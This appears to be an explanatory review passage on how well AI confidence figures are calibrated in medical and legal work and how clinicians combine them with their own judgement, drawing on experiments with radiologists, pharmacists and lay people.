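The table shows four of the nine. For each model and each measure, the researchers found the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns show how many wrong answers still scored above that cut-off.

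| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Wrong answers above cut-off, stated confidence | Wrong answers above cut-off, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 91% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 72% | 9.6% |

Token probability did better throughout. With GPT-4o, answers above its cut-off were right 98% of the time and answers below it 66% of the time, which would help a doctor decide which answers to check. But the cut-offs were often above 99%, so the raw percentage would still have misled anyone who took it at face value. Users also can't always get token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because their providers did not supply these probabilities at the time.

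The method becomes much weaker when the model writes a diagnosis instead of a multiple-choice letter. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model writes as five tokens. The first, "Ant", had a low probability, but the rest of the word was then almost certain to follow, and the average over the five tokens came to 0.754. That average mostly measures how predictable the spelling is. Even in multiple-choice tests, the most probable first token can differ from the answer the model writes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article on the use of LLMs in law, cites earlier experiments in which the two differed more than 60% of the time.

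**Agreement among repeated answers** can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. Developers ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the wording of the reply, and count how often the most common answer comes up. If it comes up 45 times in 50, the score is 90%. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 such answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and found that agreement and correctness were only loosely related. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, but its most common answer to those questions was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate.

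A model that has learned a mistake will repeat it. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is a fever, which could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. Flu is so common in the training data that the model answers "flu" nearly every time, so its answers agree even though a fever alone is weak evidence for any one of these illnesses. Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In an exploratory check, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

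**Verbalised confidence** is the easiest figure to get, because one just asks the model for it. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 medical exam questions to each of six LLMs and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each answer. ECE ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but came fifth on calibration. These calibration errors are smaller than those Bentegeac and colleagues found in most of the older models, but a low ECE does not show that the ratings help find wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time and states 95 after every answer would have an ECE of 0.05, better than any of the six, yet its ratings would be useless for finding its errors. Boie and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their ECE figures cannot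 rule this out.

Other tests are less reassuring. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* examined explanations of radiology findings written for patients and found a correlation of at most 0.124 between stated certainty and accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 LLMs on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. On the 200 questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Brier scores for 15 models ranged from 0.103 (best) to 0.367 (worst), and several models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the true odds of being right.

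No method performs best in every setting. Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods on open-ended diagnosis, revealing the patient's information in six steps. Stated confidence generally rose most dependably as the diagnoses became more accurate. It was also the best method for separating right from wrong diagnoses in doctor-patient conversations, but it did this poorly on cases from the US licensing exam, where agreement did best. Stated confidence had also done poorly on that exam in the earlier comparison. A hospital therefore learns little about its own system from a method's results on a different set of questions.

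Ren and colleagues also point out that, with all 27 methods, a high score can hide missing information about the patient. A model may correctly guess food poisoning from stomach pain and a fever when appendicitis would fit too and nobody has asked enough questions to tell them apart. Their remedy is to look up the expected symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and have the model check which ones the patient has, lacks or has not mentioned. In their example, a hasty diagnosis of appendicitis scores 30 out of 100.

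Far fewer measurements exist for legal questions. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) had chatbots rate their confidence in legal conclusions from 1 to 10 and found high-confidence error rates of 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. In the most detailed test, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Demir gave models passages from US court opinions and asked which of five listed holdings the court had cited a case for. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, he replaced the right holding with one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six ordinary LLMs still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

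Demir also tested four "decision models", a new type of system built on an LLM that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items. Its ECE was 0.056, but it answered "none" in 26% of the items where the right holding was listed. Requiring two models to agree gave a better tradeoff. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of all items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model chose the same one, the error rate fell to 9.4%, but a person had to review 12.7% of items even though the right holding was on the list, up from 3.0%. Many lawyers would accept that tradeoff, although in real research they rarely have five candidate holdings to choose from.

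### When past accuracy stops being a guide

Every correction described so far relies on past cases and works only while new cases resemble them. A correction can fail at a new hospital even if the disease looks the same there. Suppose 10% of the patients scanned at the first hospital have the disease, and the model correctly gives patients with certain findings a 50% chance of having it. Those findings raise the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of nine. If only 2% of the patients scanned at the new hospital have the disease, the same findings raise the odds from 1:49 to 9:49, a chance of about 16%. The model still gives 50%, however, because the scan looks the same.

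Adjusting the figures on local cases can repair that kind of error. It helps less if the model misreads images from the new hospital's scanner, because the ranking of cases may then be wrong too. Results from Senoglu and colleagues show how large the combined effect can be. ConfTuner, an existing training method for stated confidence, had an ECE of 0.068 on the kind of image questions it was trained on, and 0.229 and 0.360 on two harder sets from elsewhere. On the hardest set, where models got only about a fifth of the questions right, no method could separate right from wrong answers. Reasoning models show a similar pattern outside medicine. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one way of combining stated confidence with repeated answers had an ECE of 17.6 points on familiar types of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Retraining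 cut these to 9.7 and 18.2, so the error was still nearly twice as large on unfamiliar questions.

A good overall figure can also hide errors that cancel out. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 95% of the time for one group of patients and 65% for another of the same size, the overall accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero. Boie and colleagues found that calibration varied between medical specialties, with an average ECE of 0.041 for skin questions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Rare patient groups are harder to check, because a hospital may see too few such patients in a year to estimate accuracy for them.

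Changes in practice also make old cases misleading. A sepsis model may have learned from patients whom doctors treated late. If its alerts lead to earlier treatment, fewer flagged patients will deteriorate and its risk figures will be too high. The law can also change overnight. One question in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* depended on whether a 2018 amendment applied retrospectively. Meta AI answered as if the point were settled, with a stated confidence of 10 out of 10, and missed that an earlier ruling on it, *Katta Sujatha Reddy*, had been recalled. A lawyer moving between jurisdictions runs the same risk, since a time limit that is correct in one state may be wrong in another, however often the model has been right about it in the first.

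The most extreme failures come from cases outside the training data. A classifier trained on blood cells has to divide 100% probability among types of blood cell, even when given a chest X-ray. Wang and colleagues report that their method detected such misplaced images 11% to 97% better than deep ensembles did, though these are the developers' own results. LLMs have no fixed list of categories, but they can fail similarly. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Maximin Lange, who saw models report the same numerical confidence for patients unlike any in their training data as for a textbook case. Lange's observation comes from an interview and doesn't include how often this happened.

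### Legal questions without an answer key

Researchers can measure calibration, like reliance, only if somebody can mark each answer right or wrong. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) describes two obstacles to this in law. First, the recorded outcome of a case can depend on an appeal, a settlement or a procedural decision. About a third of the civil cases that Lera and colleagues collected ended in settlement, so no court decided who was right. Second, legal rules may not determine a single answer. Nobody has a list of right answers to hard cases to test a model against, even if such answers exist in principle, as the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued.

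Researchers often treat the court's decision as the correct answer. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) did so with cases that had split the judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 picked the winning side only slightly more than half the time, and the models agreed with one another more often than with the court. Because some of the judges had also disagreed with the majority, a model that did so was not necessarily wrong. The agreement among models is not evidence that they were right either, because it could have come from similar training data or from case summaries that favoured one side.

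Experts also disagree about how to label legal data. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested models on finding passages in French court decisions that rely on a law without naming it. Experts had disagreed about a third of the examples, and every model had a higher calibration error on those than on the rest. Some of that error comes from the models, but some may arise because another expert would have labelled the examples differently.

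Calibration is still possible for legal questions about a definite event. When Lera and colleagues' model gave a probability above 90%, its forecast was right for 97% of filings where it predicted a plaintiff's win and 95% where it predicted a loss. Only about one filing in twenty received such a confident forecast. The model predicts how a dispute will end, which may depend on money and patience as much as on the merits, and a client who settles because of a pessimistic forecast changes the outcome being predicted.

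Uncertainty figures are harder to score when the question is how to interpret a text. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that asking an LLM such a question assumes there is one correct answer. Its example is the old puzzle of whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An 80% figure for "yes" could be tested if it were a forecast of how a particular court would rule, or an estimate of the share of ordinary readers who would agree. If it expresses only the model's confidence, there is nothing to check it against.

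## How a professional should combine the figure with their own judgement

A professional must still decide how to use a well-calibrated figure. For example, a doctor may know that 80% of patients with a given model output have pneumonia, but she has to decide how much to change her own opinion and what to do about the patient. Probability theory shows what an ideal user would do, so researchers can compare real users with that ideal.

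### When to act

If a doctor treats a patient who has probability p of a disease, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − p. If she doesn't treat, the chance of a miss is p. Treating is the better choice when

(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm < p × cost of a miss

Solving for p gives the action threshold, the probability above which she should treat:

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

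If failing to treat a patient who has the disease is nine times as harmful as treating one who doesn't, the threshold for treatment is a 10% probability of disease. An error in the model's figure changes this decision only if it puts the figure on the wrong side of the threshold. A model that gives 40% when the true probability is 15% does no harm here, because both figures call for treatment. But a model that gives 12% when the true probability is 8% leads to needless treatment.

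How bad a false alarm is compared with a miss is a value judgement, so the threshold for acting varies between people and tasks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, inferred radiologists' judgements from their recommendations on chest X-rays. The typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at a probability of one in three. That radiologist would act at 40% but not at 15%.

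In law the threshold can be very low. Suppose an AI gives a 90% probability that a client has another year to sue. Filing this week would cost an extra £500, and missing the deadline would lose a claim worth £50,000. The threshold is about 1%, so a 10% chance that the AI is wrong is ample reason to file now.

### Combining two opinions

A doctor usually has her own opinion before she sees the AI's figure. The standard way to combine the two is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply in odds. Suppose 10% of similar patients have the disease, the AI's calibrated output is 80%, and the doctor's own estimate from separate evidence is 20%.

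1. The base rate of 10% is odds of 1:9, and the AI's 80% is odds of 4:1. The AI's evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by 36. This factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such an output is among patients with the disease than among those without it.
2. The doctor's 20% is odds of 1:4. Multiplying by 36 gives 9:1, or 90%.

The doctor's 20% and the AI's 80% combine to 90% because the doctor's figure is twice the base rate, so her evidence also points towards the disease. Moving halfway to the AI's figure, as the pathologists did on average, would give 50%, which is far too cautious here.

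The doctor's starting opinion also changes how high the AI's figure must be before she acts. With the same base rate and a 10% action threshold, a doctor whose own starting estimate is 5% should treat if the AI's figure is above 19%, while one whose estimate is 20% should treat unless the figure is below about 5%. Few people can do this calculation in their heads during a ward round, but software can do it and display the result. The next section describes a trial of such a display.

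### When both opinions rest on the same evidence

The multiplication is valid only if the two opinions rest on separate evidence. A radiologist and an AI who look at the same X-ray mostly share the same evidence. If both notice the same shadow, neither knows anything else, and 80% of patients with such a shadow have the disease, each gives 80%. Multiplying the radiologist's odds of 4:1 by 36 gives 144:1, or over 99%, but this counts the shadow twice. The true chance is still 80%, because the second opinion adds no new evidence.

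Most real cases fall between these extremes. The radiologist may know about the patient's cough, and the AI may detect a pattern that she overlooked. She should multiply her odds only by what the AI's output adds to the evidence she already has. That factor is hard to estimate, and it can lower her odds even when the AI's figure is above the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 10% and she puts the chance of disease at 60% because of a shadow. If the AI usually gives such shadows 80% but gives this one 30%, she should lower her estimate. A radiologist who treats the output as independent evidence will raise it instead, because 30% is above the base rate.

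The same problem affects a lawyer who asks a chatbot about a point she has just read in a textbook. If the chatbot learned the point from that textbook, its agreement is little extra evidence that the point is correct.

### When a check is worth its cost

A professional can also check the AI's answer before using it. The basic rule is to check when

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

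The token-probability results for GPT-4o show how a confidence score could help a professional decide which answers to check. Answers above the cut-off were wrong 2% of the time, and answers below it 34% of the time. If the burden of a check is set at 1 and the harm of an error at 20, the expected loss from leaving an answer unchecked is 0.4 above the cut-off and 6.8 below it, so only answers below the cut-off are worth checking. If the harm of an error is 100, the expected losses are 2 and 34, and every answer is worth checking.

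This version of the rule assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only half of them, its value halves. Asking a second model takes little effort, but it may catch very few errors if it tends to make the same mistakes. A check has no value if no result could change the decision. For example, a doctor who would act on any estimate above 10% gains nothing from a test that could lower a 40% estimate only to 25%.

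By this rule, accepting an answer unchecked can be the right use of limited time, so it is not always automation bias. But the person deciding may misjudge whether a check is worth the time. A lawyer, for example, may check too little because checking takes her own time, while much of the loss from an error falls on the client.

### What 227 radiologists did

Agarwal and colleagues compared real radiologists with the ideal user. They took chest X-rays from 324 past patients and asked each radiologist to estimate the probability of various abnormalities and say whether to follow them up. They varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether she saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. In two of the experiment's three versions, with 68 radiologists in total, each radiologist judged the same patients with and without the AI. "Accurate" here means close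 to the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its figures and theirs was more accurate still, so the radiologists' figures added useful information. Yet showing the radiologists the AI's figures did not significantly improve their accuracy on average, while showing them the clinical history improved it by about 4%.

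Seeing the AI's figures narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%. The radiologists did better with figures close to zero, which meant that the abnormality was very unlikely, but worse with figures in the middle of the range. An ideal user would never do worse on average for having more information.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula with two weights:

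log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

An ideal user has b = d = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for shared evidence. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. With these weights, the doctor in the earlier example would raise their estimate from 20% to 43% instead of to 90%.

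Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up with a better estimate. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, their estimates rose on average, although an ideal user's would have fallen. With the estimated weights, the radiologist who starts at 60% and sees an AI figure of 30% would make this mistake and move up to 67%.

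Agarwal and colleagues then grouped the assessments by the expected effect of this second error. The gap between the radiologists' estimates and the panel's verdict, on a 0–100 scale, changed as follows.

| Predicted effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Observed change in the gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points smaller |
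| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points larger |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points larger |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost cancel out, which explains how an accurate AI could move people's opinions without improving them on average. The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's figure was near zero, which does not fit the other explanation the researchers considered, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise an estimate but not to lower it. The formula only describes the radiologists' behaviour, and nobody observed how they reasoned.

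The finding that radiologists underweight AI can be reconciled with the mammography experiment, in which many followed wrong advice. A person who gives all AI evidence too little weight still moves towards it when it is wrong. The tasks also differed, and the mammography suggestions came with a run of correct answers to build trust. Results varied between individuals, with 48% of the radiologists improving with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which experience did not reliably predict who would benefit, but accurate beliefs about one's own accuracy did.

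### Dividing the cases instead

If people combine the two opinions badly, it may be better to keep them apart. Agarwal and colleagues worked out whether a hospital should leave each case to the AI, to a radiologist working alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's figure. The best option has the lowest total of

(cost of a miss × expected errors) + cost of the radiologist's time

Expected errors are measured in misses, with a false alarm counting as a fraction of a miss. The researchers set the cost of the radiologist's time at $10 per patient and the AI's at zero.

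For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should handle almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's figure. The division of cases that minimised errors also saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient compared with radiologists working alone. If radiologists used the AI's figure ideally, many more cases would go to radiologists who see it.

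The calculation covers one abnormality at a time, while a radiologist has to look for everything on the X-ray. It also leaves out who would be liable for a diagnosis no doctor made. Radiologists who know the AI has already removed the easy cases may read the rest differently. The Swedish screening programme was less radical, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

### Do pairs beat the better partner?

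The disappointing result in radiology is common elsewhere. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI pair with whichever had done better alone, the human or the AI, the standard Schemmer and colleagues set for appropriate reliance.

On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This average covers many fields and is not an estimate for lawyers or doctors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding the AI improved performance when the human was the better partner, but adding the human reduced it when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at recognising wrong advice about it. MIT Sloan, where the research took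 place, also lists creating content among the tasks where pairs are most likely to succeed, which might apply more to drafting a contract than to deciding whether a claim is out of time.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a later reanalysis of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis, suggests that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. In most of the papers, participants weren't told whether their decisions were right. Human–AI pairs seemed to do better in the studies that gave this feedback. When participants saw explanations of the AI's answers, pairs did better than the better partner working alone if they got feedback, and worse if they didn't. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. An earlier version had a more confident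 title, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025).

### When a calibrated figure still misleads

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that, in some situations, even a sensible user with a perfectly calibrated figure will fall short of the best possible decisions. By "sensible" they mean someone who becomes more willing to act, never less, as her own confidence or the AI's rises.

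The table adds numbers to an example from their proof. It shows how many of 600 patients have a disease, grouped by the doctor's confidence that they have it and by the AI's figure.

| Doctor's confidence | AI gives 40% | AI gives 50% | AI gives 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | no patients |
| High | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

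The AI's figures are perfectly calibrated, since the columns add up to 120 of 300, 100 of 200 and 80 of 100. The doctor's confidence is informative too, with disease rates of 20%, 50% and 60% from low to high. If false alarms and misses cost the same, the best policy is to treat the three groups in which 80 patients have the disease. That is the right decision for 480 of the 600, or 80%. But when the AI gives 50%, this policy requires the doctor to treat the patients she is moderately confident about and send home those she is highly confident about. No sensible doctor would do that, and the best she can achieve is 70%. (Using either opinion alone would give 60%.)

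The figures are right on average but wrong for each level of the doctor's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence "human-aligned" if the chance of disease never falls when the doctor's confidence, the AI's, or both rise and neither falls. With perfect alignment, some sensible policy is also the best possible one.

Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI's figure separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the table, the 50% would become 80% for patients where the doctor is moderately confident and 20% where she is highly confident. The software would therefore have to ask how confident she is before showing its figure. The new figure would already take her confidence into account, so she should act on it directly. Multiplying it by her own odds would count her evidence twice.

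The example is extreme, and there is limited evidence that misalignment matters in practice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined data on 471 lay people doing four tasks with AI advice. Participants beat the AI only at recognising cities from photographs, the task with the best alignment. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a more direct test, in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and could change their guess after seeing the AI's estimate. The AI was perfectly calibrated in all three main groups, but the researchers varied the alignment by skewing which cards players saw. When a player's first guess was not the best one,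 the final guess was the best one more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the third, by at least 15 percentage points.

Some of that difference may simply be because the researchers skewed the cards towards the AI's estimate in the worst-aligned group, which made the AI more likely to share a player's mistake than to correct it. A fourth group saw cards skewed in the same way but received recalibrated estimates from the AI. In this fairer test, the remedy produced an improvement of only about 2 percentage points.

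Alignment may also make an AI easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that with perfect alignment, the best policy is a cut-off on the AI's figure for each level of the user's confidence. A doctor with four levels of confidence, using an AI with 100 possible outputs, would have four cut-offs to learn. Without alignment, she might have to learn what to do in each of 400 combinations.

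Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over T decisions made while learning. With H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). Under perfect alignment, a simple learning algorithm can keep regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many different figures the AI can give. In tests on data from two earlier experiments, assuming perfect alignment still helped the algorithm when the alignment was only approximate. It is unknown whether people would also learn faster.

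The analysis also assumes that the user learns the right answer after every case, whatever she decided. This is true for a doctor who starts antibiotics while waiting for a laboratory culture, because the result will arrive either way. But a judge who detains a defendant doesn't find out what the defendant would have done if released.

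## Showing how sure the AI is about one answer

The 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw plain percentages and gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. They might have used that evidence better if it had been presented differently. The table shows six ways to present uncertainty about a single answer, using the example of an invented patient who probably has pneumonia.

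| Format | What the doctor might see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | Pneumonia: 80% |
| Frequency | Of 100 patients with a result like this, 80 have pneumonia |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but this looks like pneumonia" |
| Interval | Pneumonia: 80% (range 65% to 95%) |
| Highlighting | A written answer with the doubtful words shaded red |
| Prediction set | Pneumonia or heart failure |

Few experiments have tested these displays on professionals. The clinicians studied in this section are 30 pharmacists, a group of nurses and ward planners, and five medical experts who judged blood cells. The other results come from lay people, and none come from lawyers or judges.

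### Probability charts for pharmacists

Pharmacists check that each filled bottle contains the right pills before it goes to the patient. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) turned this check into an online task for 30 US pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images of the prescribed drug and accepted or rejected each one. They judged 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI's help.

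For half the pharmacists, the AI showed only whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. The other half also saw a bar chart of the probabilities behind the AI's prediction, so they could look again when the AI was unsure. The real system was over 98% accurate, but the researchers picked images that made its advice wrong for 18 of the 100 bottles. (They put the error rate at 21%, because in three more cases the AI misidentified the pills but still gave the right advice.)

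The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision. The column for pharmacists working alone gives their accuracy on the same kind of bottles.

| Bottle and advice | Decisions in each AI group | Alone | AI without chart | AI with chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 330 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 30 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
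| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 900 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 240 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the chart protected pharmacists against advice to accept the wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so 83.3% is 25 right decisions out of 30 and 76.7% is 23 out of 30. A difference of two decisions is far too small to support that conclusion. The study has more data on false alarms, where the AI advised rejecting the right drug. On these, both groups did worse than pharmacists working alone, though the drop seemed smaller with the chart.

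When the AI's advice was correct, the chart led pharmacists to catch more wrong drugs but also to reject more right ones. Suppose a pharmacy fills 10,000 bottles, 100 of them with the wrong drug, and the AI's advice is always right. At the rates in the table, pharmacists with the chart would catch 96 of the 100 errors instead of 92, but would needlessly reject about 584 good bottles instead of 79. That is nearly 120 extra rejections for each extra error caught. This may still be worthwhile, because a second look takes little time and the wrong drug can kill someone.

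Lester and colleagues suggest that the chart introduced doubt and made pharmacists more cautious. Caution cannot explain all the results, because pharmacists with the chart were more willing to accept the right drug when the AI advised against it. The two groups were also made up of different pharmacists, only 15 in each, and those with the chart were about seven years younger on average.

Pharmacists with the chart decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster per bottle than those with the AI but no chart, in all four situations. After a false alarm, for example, they took 7.6 seconds, compared with 9.3 seconds without the chart. Pharmacists who had the AI but no chart were never faster than those working alone. The time saved is surprising because the chart gave pharmacists more to read, and the age difference may be part of the reason.

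Overall, pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time alone, 94.2% with the AI and 93.1% with the AI and the chart. Lester and colleagues report that the chart increased trust in the AI. A company that chose the display pharmacists trusted more would therefore pick the one with lower overall accuracy, although that display might still be safer if missed errors matter most.

### When the score points the wrong way

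Showing an AI's confidence can do harm if the AI is poor. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 lay people sort blurred pictures into 16 categories, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some saw only the AI's top choice. Others saw all 16 categories shaded green, with darker green for higher confidence.

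When the AI was better than people at the task, showing the confidence shades raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. When the AI was worse than people, showing the shades lowered the odds by 23%, and participants changed their answers more often. This AI's confidence was also the least accurate, which may have misled people, but Tejeda Lemus and colleagues could not separate the effect of inaccurate confidence from that of inaccurate answers.

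In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) controlled the two separately. They gave 184 lay people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion marked as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made exactly half of them right. In a pilot, people working alone got about 26% of the puzzles right.

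In eight puzzles the confidence label was "calibrated", meaning high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one. In seven it was "miscalibrated", meaning high for a wrong suggestion or low for a right one. In the other five it was medium.

| Measure | Calibrated labels | Miscalibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
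| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Appropriate reliance here is the share of decisions in which people ended up right despite wrong advice, switched to correct advice, or adjusted their confidence in the right direction when they and the AI agreed. Automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people refused advice that would have corrected them with how often they took it. Both biases are ratios of odds, and a value of 1 means the two outcomes were equally common. At a conservatism bias of 6.29, people refused correct advice far more often than they took it, because the AI had marked it as low confidence.

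The result is more worrying than the gap between the columns suggests, because people followed labels that were almost useless as a guide. Each participant saw both kinds of label mixed together, and the high and low labels pointed the right way in only 8 of 15 puzzles. People also rated advice as more useful when the AI seemed sure (2.48 out of 4 for high confidence and 1.87 for low). The label's accuracy made much less difference to the ratings (2.21 for calibrated advice and 2.09 for miscalibrated).

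Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed when the labels were wrong, which would explain the small difference in ratings. A simpler possibility is that some participants could recognize a correct answer once they had read it. The experiment had no group that saw advice without labels, so it cannot show whether having labels is better than having none. Real confidence scores seldom mislead this badly, since an overconfident AI's answers can still be more accurate when its scores are higher.

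### Frequencies and intervals

A frequency such as "80 of 100 patients" means the same as 80%, but it may make it easier to picture the 20 patients for whom the answer is wrong. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested this in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, where people screened for skin cancer with an AI's help. According to Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, the frequency format helped users adjust their reliance to the AI's uncertainty. It also weakened confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Age and familiarity with statistics affected how well people worked with the AI, so doctors may benefit from frequencies more or less than lay people do.

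An interval shows a range instead of a single number. Rollwagen and colleagues built a tool that forecasts how much care a hospital ward will need over the next 30 days and how many staff will be absent. It surrounds each forecast with a 95% prediction interval, a band that should contain the true value 95% of the time. A wide band would be a reason to keep extra staff available.

The nurses and shift planners who tried the tool often misread the bands, and seeing the bands made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence would be sensible if the forecast were very uncertain, but the bands may just have confused them.

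An interval around the probability of a diagnosis is even harder to interpret than one around a staffing forecast. A ward eventually learns how many nurses it needed and can check whether that number fell within the interval. But a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, so nobody can observe whether her true probability was between 65% and 95%. Such an interval usually describes epistemic uncertainty, meaning how much the model's estimate might change with different training data. A busy doctor could easily mistake it for a range of possible outcomes.

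### A trial of updated probabilities

A planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), registered as NCT07457840, will test intervals on about 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It will also examine whether software should combine the clinician's opinion with the AI's evidence, which the radiologists did badly in their heads.

In UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, each clinician will read eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of five diagnoses from the patient's history. They will then see the AI's output, revise their estimates and choose tests and treatments. The researchers will vary whether the software combines the clinician's estimates with the AI's output and whether it shows a 95% interval. They will also make half of the AI's predictions misleading.

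Tundra Space's *Integrating AI Predictions With Clinician Expertise*, a copy of the registry entry, gives examples of the displays. The standard version shows the AI's own figure, such as "Acute Myocardial Infarction: 68%", and the three findings that contributed most to it. The combined version hides that figure and shows only how the clinician's estimate should change, for instance from 45% to 72%. In this example, the software multiplies the clinician's odds by about 3.1, from about 0.82 to 2.57.

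This display does the arithmetic for the clinician, but it could still count evidence twice. One of the three findings in the standard example is pain that spreads to the left arm, which a clinician would normally learn from the patient's history. If she already counted it in her 45%, the software should leave it out of the factor of 3.1.

The planned intervals are also unusually helpful because the simulated AI will always show wider ones when its prediction is misleading. They will extend about 12 to 15 percentage points either side of the estimate for accurate predictions, and about 18 to 23 points for misleading ones. If the intervals improve decisions, that will show the value of a reliable warning that a prediction may be wrong, which real AI systems often don't give.

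The registry entry of 9 March 2026 lists the trial as not yet recruiting, although it gives February 2026 as the start date. The researchers expect to finish in December 2026.

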